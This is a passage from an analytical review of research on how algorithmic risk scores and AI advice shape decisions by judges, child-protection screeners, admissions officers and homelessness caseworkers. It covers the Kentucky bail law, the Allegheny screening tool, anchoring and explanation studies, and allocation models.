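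Judges may respond to scores differently from the public. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) tested this in an experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information. The table gives the chance of jail or prison, as quoted in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

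| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant | Gap (poor minus affluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| With score | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

Judges were more lenient to the poor defendant when they saw no score, and to the affluent defendant, by a similar margin, when they saw one. The overall incarceration rate stayed at about 53%. If about 85 judges read each version, a rough 95% interval for the 31-point swing in the gap between defendants runs from 10 to 50 points. The swing is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the evidence that the score changed either defendant's sentence, taken separately, is borderline.

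Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges may see poverty as a partial excuse when they think about blame but as a danger sign when they think about future crime, and that a score directs their attention to future crime. This is plausible, but the team came up with the explanation after seeing the result, having tentatively expected the score to make no difference to the gap. The sentences alone also don't show whether the score made judges focus more on risk or changed their beliefs about it.

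The team deliberately wrote a case in which either probation or incarceration would be reasonable. They warn that the experiment may overstate the effect in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

### Unequal leniency in Kentucky

Real judges in Kentucky also treated Black and white defendants at the same risk level differently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk score that had previously been optional. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could override this by giving a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) analysed 383,080 initial bail decisions about men from 2009 to 2013. It found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level, and that the racial gap in release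 without money bail grew.

Differences in charges and criminal records explained little of the growth in the gap. Among low-risk defendants, most of the growth came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with a larger white population responded more strongly to the new default.

The racial gap in release rates can grow even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose one county has 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and its judge raises the release rate by 20 percentage points for everyone. Another county has 50 of each, and its judge raises the rate by 5 points for everyone. Across the two counties, the release rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants. Training each judge to treat defendants equally would not narrow this gap, because they already do.

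Among moderate-risk defendants, however, a racial gap appeared after the law even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. This looks more like judges responding unequally to the score, though they may have known facts that are missing from the data.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, confirms that Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores, and attributes this mainly to differences between judges. The paper suggests that a lenient recommendation may give judges less protection from political criticism in more racially mixed areas. The earlier version suggested instead that judges in those areas might have more experience, or might have seen more of the people they released get into trouble, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

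### Why did the gap shrink in Allegheny County?

About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the population is Black. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They also calculated scores for the earlier reports, to learn how children with the same score had been treated before screeners could see it.

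| Gap between reports involving Black and white children | Before the tool | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all reports | 10.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Screened in, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Screened in, similar reports with scores of 18–20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Child removed from home within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

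The gap narrowed most among reports with the highest scores, most of which the tool sends to investigation by default. This default gives screeners less room to treat families with the same score differently. It narrows the gap mainly by adding investigations, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think it led to more investigations of high-risk white children in particular.

Their count of missed cases, in which screeners closed the report and a child then entered foster care within six months, supports this. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children. The researchers conclude that both groups probably benefited. But among reports with the highest scores, more investigations also ended without a foster placement. Whether this harmed those families depends on whether they received useful help or only an unwelcome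 visit.

The main weakness is that scores were added to everyone's reports at once, so the screening results depend on a comparison over time. Another change in the county could have narrowed the gap. This is less likely because the gap narrowed mostly among the reports with the highest scores, and a general change in attitudes would have had to affect mainly those reports. The gap for all reports widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

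For removals, the researchers could use abuse reports as a comparison group, because state law requires an investigation of every such report whatever its score. This comparison gives an estimated reduction of 1.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from about zero to 3.5. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals must come from a change in which families they visit.

The software fault described earlier, which made scores too high more often for white children, could also have led screeners to send more of them to investigation, narrowing the gap by accident. Rittenhouse and colleagues used recalculated scores, but screeners had responded to the original ones, so this remains possible. They say the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, in which case it probably contributed little. Two of the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under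 contract to the county.

The tool seems to have made the racial gap in decisions more similar across screeners. Among 29 screeners who worked both before and after it was introduced, the gap varied much less from person to person afterwards. Some of the earlier variation may have been chance, since a screener needed only 20 calls in each period to be included.

### Did the tool or the workers reduce the gap?

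*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that Allegheny's workers, using the tool, made decisions with a smaller racial disparity than the tool would have produced alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Both can be right. For example, the gap could be 15 points with the tool alone, 11 with workers alone and 8 when workers use the tool. This could happen if the tool led screeners who were too quick to investigate Black families to hold back, and screeners noticed when a family's long record made the present danger look greater than it was. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody designed the tool to work without people, so the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical. The comparison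 still matters to a county deciding how much freedom to give its screeners, because requiring them to follow every score might widen the gap again.

### Race and poverty in 121 counties

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) offers weaker evidence of narrowing. Eiermann analysed just over a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. These counties used scores during investigations, when caseworkers decide whether to confirm that maltreatment took place. In most of them, a high score triggered a closer review by the caseworker and a supervisor. Eiermann matched children investigated after a county adopted its tool to similar children investigated there earlier.

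Confirmations fell by 0.8 percentage points overall, 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 for Hispanic children. The fall of 0.5 points for white children was not statistically significant. The fall was only 0.3 points larger for Black children than for white children, with a standard error of about 0.4, so these results don't establish that the racial gap narrowed. In a check that left out the months closest to the tools' arrival, the estimated effect for Black children was zero. When Eiermann repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived a year earlier, confirmations for Hispanic children appeared to rise by 1.3 points, so these rates can change by as much as the estimated effect without any tool.

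Confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance, so Eiermann concludes that the tools increased state intervention among poor children. However, Eiermann did not estimate the effect for poor children directly. The real scores were unavailable, so Eiermann built a substitute model to sort children by risk.

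The estimates by risk group don't fit the overall result very well. Their average across the ten equal-sized groups is a rise in confirmations of about 0.3 points, but the estimate for all children is a fall of 0.8 points. Eiermann matched children separately within each group, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The difference between high-risk and low-risk children is still more convincing than the difference between races, because it is larger and is what we would expect from a tool that flags high-risk cases.

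The randomised trials in child protection leave it unclear whether showing a score widens or narrows racial gaps, because their estimates of those gaps were mostly too imprecise to show a change.

### What might explain the different results?

In Allegheny County, the bias that existed before the tool explains much of the narrowing. Screeners had treated Black and white children with the same score differently, most of all at high scores, and the gap shrank most at those scores. Prior bias does not explain what happened with Skeem and colleagues' judges. Both defendants had the same risk information, so judges who moved towards it should have treated the two more alike, but the gap between the poorer and richer defendants reversed. Something about the score must have changed how the judges interpreted poverty.

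The gap also widened in Kentucky's courts, so the contrast between vignettes and real decisions can't explain the direction of the results. It may help explain their size, because the 31-point swing among judges is far larger than any change in the field studies. Poverty or race can affect a decision more when a borderline case is described briefly than when the full file is available.

All the evidence of widening here comes from criminal justice, and all the evidence of narrowing comes from child protection. This doesn't establish that scores widen gaps when officials punish and narrow them when officials protect, because the settings differ in too many other ways. In Kentucky, the default favoured leniency and a judge could override it by giving a reason, while in Allegheny the default favoured intervention and a screener needed a supervisor's permission to override it. An investigation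 is also hard to classify, since it may protect a child but feel like a punishment to the parents. No study has given the same officials the same scores for both kinds of decision.

People may also accept a score that fits a stereotype and discount one that contradicts it. Green and Chen's results partly fit this explanation. High scores influenced predictions more for Black defendants, as the explanation implies. Low scores should then have influenced predictions less for Black defendants, but they had the same influence for both races. The experiment on teachers described earlier found that members of the public gave advice more weight when it fitted a stereotype, but a later version with civil servants did not find this.

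The results for Kentucky's moderate-risk defendants fit the stereotype explanation, but Albright points to another possible explanation. The "moderate" label covered everyone with 6 to 13 points, so a judge who saw only the label might use race to guess where in that range a defendant fell, assuming that Black defendants tended to be nearer the top.

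## Does the form in which the prediction is shown matter?

The clearest evidence that the form of a prediction can change decisions, even when its content stays the same, comes from Kentucky. Bail judges there heard a risk label of "low", "moderate" or "high", but not the points behind it. In June 2011 the state attached advice to two of the labels without changing how it calculated them, and judges began releasing many more people without money bail. There is less research on when to show a score, how certain to make it look and whether to explain it, and several of the experiments leave the main question open.

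### The same prediction, with and without advice

Pretrial officers in Kentucky scored a defendant's risk using twelve yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists them all. A pending case counted for 7 of the 24 possible points, which was enough to make a defendant at least a moderate risk. An officer then described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The 2011 law made the risk level, previously optional, a compulsory part of that call. The law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

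Albright studied about 131,000 of these decisions, made between March 2011 and June 2013. The law raised the rate of release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, whose rate hardly changed. The table gives a sharper comparison, showing how much more often defendants just below each cut-off between labels avoided money bail than those just above it.

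| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between low (5 points) and moderate (6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Between moderate (13 points) and high (14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The advice can't explain all of the 12.7-point gap, because defendants just below the upper cut-off also had a milder label and fewer of them had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting 6.5 from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the advice, compared with a release rate of 16% just above the cut-off.

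Some of those 6.2 points could still come from judges hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimates how many there were from the lower cut-off, where the state gave the same advice on both sides. If the gap there grew from 7.9 to 9.9 points only because more judges heard the label, judges must already have been hearing it in about 80% of cases. The label's effect at the upper cut-off could then be at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, and judges hearing it for the first time could account for a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the advice, which is the 30–40% increase that Albright reports. The range accounts only for this doubt and not for sampling error, which is considerable because the data from before the law cover less than three months.

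After the law, someone with 5 points, just below the lower cut-off, was about ten percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than someone with 6, although their risk was almost the same and the state gave the same advice about both. The choice of label therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the advice. Broad categories can also hide differences. In the homelessness data, three risk categories concealed most of the conflicts between priorities that exact probabilities revealed.

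### Why would advice change a judge's mind?

Albright's model assumes that judges worry about blame. Let p be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant without money bail, and M the cost to the judge if that happens. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to the judge of that detention. Misconduct after a judge has required money bail costs the judge nothing, because the strict decision then looks right. The judge requires money bail when pM is greater than qD, or

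p > qD/M.

If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, M falls and the threshold rises. A low score can similarly protect a judge from blame for releasing someone.

If recommendations only conveyed predictions, the law should have had no effect, since judges already had the predictions. Albright therefore takes the increase in releases as a sign that the advice changed judges' incentives. But the advice may also have changed judges' predictions. A label such as "moderate" ranks defendants without quantifying their risk, and a judge who had assumed it meant a 40% risk might lower that estimate on learning that the legislature wanted such defendants released. Albright partly answers this objection with defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero. Judges could hardly have learned much about these defendants' risk from the law, yet the share released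 without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

Other explanations besides blame remain. The advice came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a couple of words to the pretrial officer were enough. A recommendation that isn't set by law might have less effect. Still, there is similar evidence from outside Kentucky. The tick on Virginia's sentencing worksheet reduced the chance of jail or prison by about 6 percentage points among people with nearly identical scores. Albright also cites David Hausman's study of American immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release, though the agency changed its predictions at the same time.

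The state also chose how lenient its advice would be. It recommended release for every score below 14, whereas matching what Kentucky's judges were already doing would have meant recommending it only for scores below 4. A prediction without advice leaves officials to apply their own thresholds, and can give those thresholds more influence. Kentucky's advice instead pulled judges towards the state's threshold. The extra releases were a correction when judged by the state's goal, even if no judge's beliefs about risk became more accurate.

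### When the official knows better

The same pull does harm when the official has good reason to disagree. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an official who suffers an extra loss when a mistake goes against a recommendation. The extra loss might come from an audit, a public scandal, or people's tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains.

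In this model, caution costs a only when it turns out to be needless, and a risky choice costs b when it goes wrong. The official should be cautious when the risk is above a/(a + b). If the algorithm recommends caution, the prospect of having ignored it adds an amount d to b, and the threshold falls to

a/(a + b + d).

If a is 3, b is 7 and d is 5, the threshold falls from 30% to 20%. A judge who has listened to the defendant and puts the risk at 25%, even after taking the recommendation into account, will now detain someone the court would want released, and what the judge learned in the courtroom will no longer affect the decision.

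How much this matters depends on how much worse an error feels when it goes against the recommendation. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the official and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the bad outcome occurs whenever the two add up to 1 or more. If false alarms and missed bad outcomes are equally serious, an official working alone errs in 25% of cases. A recommendation based on whether the algorithm's number is above one half reduces this to 12.5%. If errors against the recommendation feel twice as bad as other errors, the rate rises only to 13.9%. It returns to 25% if the official always follows the recommendation. A moderate fear of contradicting the algorithm therefore removes little of the benefit in this example, but McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some situations any recommendation is worse than none.

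They suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation officials are afraid to contradict, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. An official who sees no recommendation can infer that the case is a middling one, and the official's threshold stays the same. Showing a score without a recommendation may not be enough, because a doctor can read a high score as an instruction to order a test. Withholding some scores could then improve decisions, even though doctors would have less information. This part of the theory can't be tested in Kentucky, because the state never recommended money bail for anyone.

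### Does it help to ask for a judgement first?

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have recently seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement* (Vaccaro and Waldo, 2019) examined how people use COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that collaboration between humans and machines doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes. If the score acts as an anchor, an obvious precaution is to have officials commit to their own judgement before they see it.

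Committing first doesn't stop people from moving a long way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI system's assessment of the same case and then gave a final answer. The measure of influence was

(final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer),

which is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its answer. The average was 0.51, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. This matters for child protection screeners, who often have only minutes for each report.

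*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the result as moderate anchoring, but the figure doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. An expert who is about as accurate as the AI but makes different errors should move roughly halfway toward the AI's answer. The experts always answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether this order made them more independent.

Other professionals who formed a judgement before seeing the score have revised it much less. Screening teams in Douglas County, who looked up the score only after discussing a report, rarely changed their decision, and the British GPs kept their original referral answer three times out of four. A first judgement can also become an anchor, so asking for one protects any private knowledge or bias the official brings to the case.

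### Do experts react to the arbitrary part of a score?

A score can look more certain than it is, because a slightly different model would often have given the same person a different number. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used this in a field experiment at a highly selective American university. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. One was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two, and they were about equally accurate (AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on one test). Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, and the model that produced each score was chosen at random.

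The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%). Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised these applicants' chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

Their data are consistent with a larger effect than this suggests. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The 95% interval for the effect of showing the higher score runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, so the higher score could have increased an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. Among applicants whose two scores differed, 45% had scores only one step apart, and few people would expect one step to matter much.

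It is also unclear whether the officers used the scores at all. Lee and colleagues note that admission rates rose with the displayed score, and describe the scores as consequential inputs. But the models were trained to predict this university's decisions from much of the same material that officers read, so their scores would have matched the officers' decisions fairly well even if no officer had looked at them. No group worked without scores, so the experiment can't show whether officers used them. The university had introduced the scores, without a cut-off or recommendation, to help officers decide which applications to read early, and officers may have used them for little else.

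This experiment varied the uncertain part of a score without telling officers it was uncertain. They saw one number, with no range and no sign that another model disagreed. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did see such disagreement. They predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want another date. They then read predictions and written explanations from a panel of five AI advisers, and could change their answer. When four of the five advisers agreed, accuracy improved after the advice in all three tasks, but when the panel split almost evenly, accuracy did not improve measurably in any task.

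*More Isn't Always Better* attributes this to the uncertainty that a split creates, which it says undermined people's decisions. A simpler explanation is that an even split contains little information about which side is right, so participants had little to gain from it. In a real agency, caseworkers could still use disagreement between the models to identify files that deserve a closer reading.

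### Explanations that agree with the reader

Designers often add an explanation to help people recognise and reject bad predictions, but the evidence that this works is not encouraging. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 members of the public judged loan applications with an AI system's recommendations. Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features of the application had influenced the recommendation, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome of the loan. With about 40 people in each group, the higher rate for predicted outcomes could be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that either kind of explanation helped people catch errors.

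Some people would rather not see an explanation of a risk score. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. Roughly 80% chose to see an AI system's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how it had reached them. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the scores. An explanation that officials must click to see may therefore reach only those who already want to question the prediction.

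An explanation can also flatter the reader's existing views. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, first had 167 people make predictions without AI, and inferred from their answers which facts each person relied on. The tasks were again income, reoffending and dating. In the main phase, each person made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The predictions were always the AI's own. Yang and colleagues changed only the explanation, by mixing the AI's real criteria with the participant's:

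displayed weight = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × participant's weight.

Each participant made ten decisions at each of five values of α, from 0 to 1, where α is how much the explanation reflects the participant's own weights instead of the AI's. Suppose the AI gives a defendant's age a weight of 0.7 and criminal record 0.3, while the participant gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At α = 0.75, the explanation shows about 0.33 for age and 0.67 for criminal record. The participant would see the record as mattering about twice as much as age, when the prediction depended mostly on age.

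In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. For dating, even an α of 0.25 had an effect. In the reoffending task, agreement didn't change significantly, but people's trust and satisfaction rose. Yang and colleagues believe that people stay cautious when the stakes are high. This is possible, but the answers had no real consequences in any of the tasks, and a significant result in two tasks but not the third doesn't show that the tasks differ.

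Explanations like these do more to weaken the influence of a person's priorities on a decision than to amplify it. A participant who cares about criminal records moves towards a prediction that depends on age, believing that the AI also gives weight to criminal records. The AI's criteria gain influence over the decision, but the participant credits their own. The participant may become more attached to those criteria and more inclined to rely on them next time, but the experiment measured agreement and attitudes, not lasting changes in how people judge.

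Participants disliked the adjustment of explanations when they learned of it. In the reoffending task, 71.8% objected to it and 95.2% thought it had to be disclosed. In earlier research, explaining a system's recommendations did not make Dutch police officers trust them more. Those explanations weren't tailored to each officer, so personalised explanations may increase trust even though ordinary ones did not.

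### Written advice from a language model

A risk tool gives an official a number, while a language model can give a paragraph of advice. The number measures one stated outcome and is the same for every official who looks up the case. The paragraph can contain selected facts from the file, an assessment of which ones matter, a recommended action and arguments for it. It therefore combines several display choices that researchers have tried to study separately, and an agency that found an effect would struggle to tell which choice caused it.

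Some evidence suggests that giving reasons for a recommendation can make decisions worse. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research by a team from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals with help from AI. Recommendations with reasons may have led to worse decisions than recommendations alone, because the reasons made bad advice more convincing. Judging a proposal differs from judging a family, but a fluent argument about a parent could easily mislead a caseworker in the same way.

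Advice can also make people too willing to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points. The share of correct answers also fell, by about 17 points, or 11 when participants had something at stake. This casts some doubt on the GP experiment, where much of the improvement came from undecided doctors reaching a decision after seeing a cancer score. The score was a good guide in that experiment, and the extra decisions mostly agreed with national guidance. With poor advice, the same readiness to decide would produce confident mistakes, and an official who might otherwise have asked for more information would not.

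Officials can also look for agreement when they talk with a language model, which they can't do with a fixed score. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people chose between AI advisers that matched their values in the recommended decision, in the reasons given, or in both. For drafting advice to a friend, 27% wanted no adviser. Among the rest, 38% chose the full match, 32% the adviser that matched only in its decision, and 29% the one that matched only in its reasons. The preference for agreement was slight, since random choice would have given each adviser a third. It became stronger when people moved from reading advice to choosing an adviser for a new task.

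The language model may also favour certain households. Given only predictions, most of the models that Pokharel and colleagues tested favoured the homeless household likely to do best. A caseworker who asks such a model whom to house could get advice that reflects this preference but reads like a neutral summary of the file. A trial could measure the effect on caseworkers' decisions by giving them all the same facts and predictions, and randomly varying whether the written advice argues for the neediest household, argues for the one likely to do best, or makes no recommendation.

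## How should a decision aid be designed to serve an institution's goals?

For years, the US federal government has given homelessness services two aims that can conflict. Its guidance was to house the people with the most severe needs first, but it also judged services by how many people became homeless again. If an agency gives its caseworkers risk scores without saying which aim comes first, each caseworker has to decide. The agency can avoid this by stating its goal, showing the prediction that the goal depends on, and checking whether different caseworkers then make similar choices. Experiments support some of this advice, but much of it is inference.

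### What federal policy now asks for

In a 2014 notice, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set a needs-first rule for permanent supportive housing, which combines long-term help with rent and support from a caseworker. HUD criticised programmes that selected the tenants most likely to succeed, because this had not effectively reduced chronic homelessness. In 2016, HUD replaced the notice with a similar one that also covered how an area should rank everyone waiting for this housing on a single list.

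HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled both notices without setting a new order of priority, and *New HUD Guidance* (2026) explains that each area may set its own. The needs-first aim remains in a 2017 notice on coordinated entry, the shared process an area uses to assess people and refer them to services. HUD intended this process to help areas prioritise the people most in need, according to *HUD Publishes Coordinated Entry Requirements for Homeless Assistance Programs*, by NAHRO, an association of housing officials.

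HUD also rewards results. Its *FY 2026 Continuum of Care Competition and Youth Homelessness Demonstration Program Grants* offered areas a share of about $4 billion and scored their applications out of 200 points, before bonuses. Areas could earn up to 6 points for low rates of return to homelessness and up to 12 for growth in people's earnings. Full marks on returns required, among other things, that fewer than 8% of people who had left for permanent housing became homeless again within two years. Both measures give areas some reason to favour people who would do well anyway.

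HUD may not be able to use this scoring. An appeals court let the overhaul of its funding go ahead in September (Raymond, *Trump administration can proceed with homelessness program overhaul, US court rules*, 2026). But on 20 November a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that HUD could not make the funding changes, according to *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026) by the National Homelessness Law Center, which helped represent the plaintiffs. The ruling appears to cover the 2026 competition. An agency that builds a decision aid now can't simply take its goal from federal policy and has to choose one itself.

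### One place and three households

Suppose an agency has one place in transitional housing and three households that need it. The two that don't get it will go to a shelter. For simplicity, assume the predictions are exact.

| Household | Risk of return from shelter | Risk of return from housing | Fall in risk | Expected returns among all three if this household gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
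| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

A caseworker who puts the greatest need first houses A. One who wants the best outcome for whoever gets the place houses C. One who wants the largest treatment effect (the largest fall in risk) houses B. Housing B leads to the fewest expected returns, 1.40 (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.30). Housing A leads to 0.20 more, which an agency may accept to help the worst-off household.

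An agency judged on returns to homelessness may not want to house B, because HUD's measure covers only people who leave for permanent housing. If only the household that gets the place goes on to permanent housing, the measured return rate would be 70% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The agency would look best by housing C, even though housing B would prevent more homelessness.

The display also affects which goals a caseworker can pursue. The next table shows what each caseworker would do with different columns on the screen.

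| Shown on screen | Greatest need | Best outcome | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from shelter only | A | Probably C | Cannot tell |
| Risk from housing only | Probably A | C | Cannot tell |
| Fall in risk only | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | B |
| Both risks | A | C | B |

The word "probably" is needed because the caseworker has to assume that households at high risk in one service are also at high risk in the other, which is true here. A caseworker who wants the largest effect has no similar assumption to rely on. Seeing only the risk in shelter, they may suppose that the household in most danger has the most to gain, and choose household A, which gains least. Ordinary risk scores are like this first column because they estimate what will happen without help.

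Showing both risks lets every caseworker act on a goal, but caseworkers may choose different goals. The agency therefore has to tell them which goal to pursue as well as show them both risks.

### State the goal precisely

"Help the most vulnerable" is too vague to settle the choice between A and B, since B could be called vulnerable too. A usable instruction would be "give the place to the household most likely to need homeless services again within two years if it stays in a shelter" or "give the place to the household whose risk would fall most".

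The homelessness experiment offers some support for stating a goal, since most participants followed one when they saw only predictions. A better test would show caseworkers full files with predictions and tell a random half which goal to pursue. If the instruction works, those caseworkers' decisions should match the agency's goal more often, and they should agree with each other more often.

### Predict what the goal depends on

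An agency that prioritizes the greatest need has to predict what will happen without the service. An agency that wants the largest effect also has to predict what will happen with the service, which is much harder to do accurately.

This is difficult partly because errors add up. Suppose each risk estimate for the three households has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.08. The model would correctly rank A above B on risk from shelter about 96% of the time. It would correctly rank B above C on fall in risk only about 73% of the time, because that comparison combines the errors in four estimates and the true difference is smaller. An agency might reasonably choose a simpler goal that it can measure well over a better one that it can't measure well.

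The other part is that nobody sees what would have happened to the same household in a different service. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, tried to estimate this from the St. Louis records by predicting each household's risk of return under four services: shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing (temporary help with rent) and prevention (short-term help for households about to lose their homes).

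The researchers then asked how many returns the city could have avoided with the places it had. For each of 166 weeks, a computer reassigned that week's households to minimise

Σ p(i, j) × x(i, j).

Here p(i, j) is household i's predicted risk in service j, and x(i, j) is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 otherwise. Every household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than it actually took that week.

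| | Actual assignment | Fewest predicted returns | Fewest returns, with a limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted returns among 10,043 households | 2,855 | 2,611 | 2,644 |
| Households with a lower risk than before | – | 3,522 | 2,619 |
| Households with a higher risk than before | – | 2,133 | 1,678 |

The new assignment reduced predicted returns by 244, or 8.5%. The paper reports a smaller reduction, 5.57%, because it compares the prediction for the new assignment with the 2,765 actual returns instead of the prediction for the old assignment.

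Even the predicted gain of 244 is probably too high, because the same model's predictions were used to choose the assignments and to estimate the gain. Suppose a household has a true risk of 0.40 in either of two services, but the model predicts 0.45 in the service the household had and 0.35 in the other. The computer moves the household and counts a gain of 0.10 that doesn't exist. Caseworkers also chose which service each household got, perhaps for reasons missing from the records, and Kube and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the estimated effects.

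More than a fifth of households did worse under the new assignment, but they were not mainly the neediest. Of the households already homeless when they entered the system, 80% ended up with a lower risk and 10% with a higher one. Those made worse off had an average monthly income of about $2,009, compared with $872 for those who gained, but they also had more children (1.4 on average, compared with 0.5). An agency that gives priority to families might therefore reject this assignment, although it appears to do well on both efficiency and need.

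In the last column of the table, the researchers did not allow any household's risk to rise by more than five percentage points. This prevented the largest losses and still kept 211 of the 244 avoided returns, or about 86%. However, the limit is measured from the old assignment, as if that assignment were fair. A household that caseworkers had wrongly sent to a shelter was not guaranteed a better placement, while one that had been lucky in its old assignment kept most of its advantage.

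No caseworker saw these predictions. The exercise shows what a computer might achieve by making the decisions itself, as did the bail simulation that encouraged the use of risk scores in court. Caseworkers who saw the predictions might achieve much less or improve on them.

### Scoring what an intervention would change

Imai and colleagues propose a more general way to connect predictions to goals in *Triage Score*. A triage score gives the probability that a person belongs to each of the four types described earlier. The institution then states how good or bad each decision would be for each type. The best decision is the one with the highest value of

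Σ s(y) × u(d, y),

where s(y) is the probability that the person is of type y, and u(d, y) is the value of making decision d for someone of that type.

Take two defendants whose ordinary risk scores are the same.

| Type | Defendant 1 | Defendant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested either way | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rearrested only with cash bail | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rearrested only without cash bail | 0.20 | 0.35 |
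| Rearrested either way | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total risk without cash bail | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total risk with cash bail | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Suppose a court regards cash bail as one fifth as bad as a rearrest, so that bail is justified only if it lowers the risk of rearrest by more than 0.20. Two defendants each have a risk of 0.40 without bail. Bail would lower the first defendant's risk by 0.10 and the second's by 0.35, so it is justified only for the second. A judge who looks only at the risk without bail would require it from both, because 0.40 is above 0.20.

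Nobody can observe a defendant's type, since that would mean seeing the same person both released and bailed. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the value of a decision is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happens after the decision and one that depends on what would have happened after the alternative. A researcher then needs only the two total risks in the table, not the exact mix of types. The second part also lets a court treat needless bail as a wrong in itself, which the researchers call regret.

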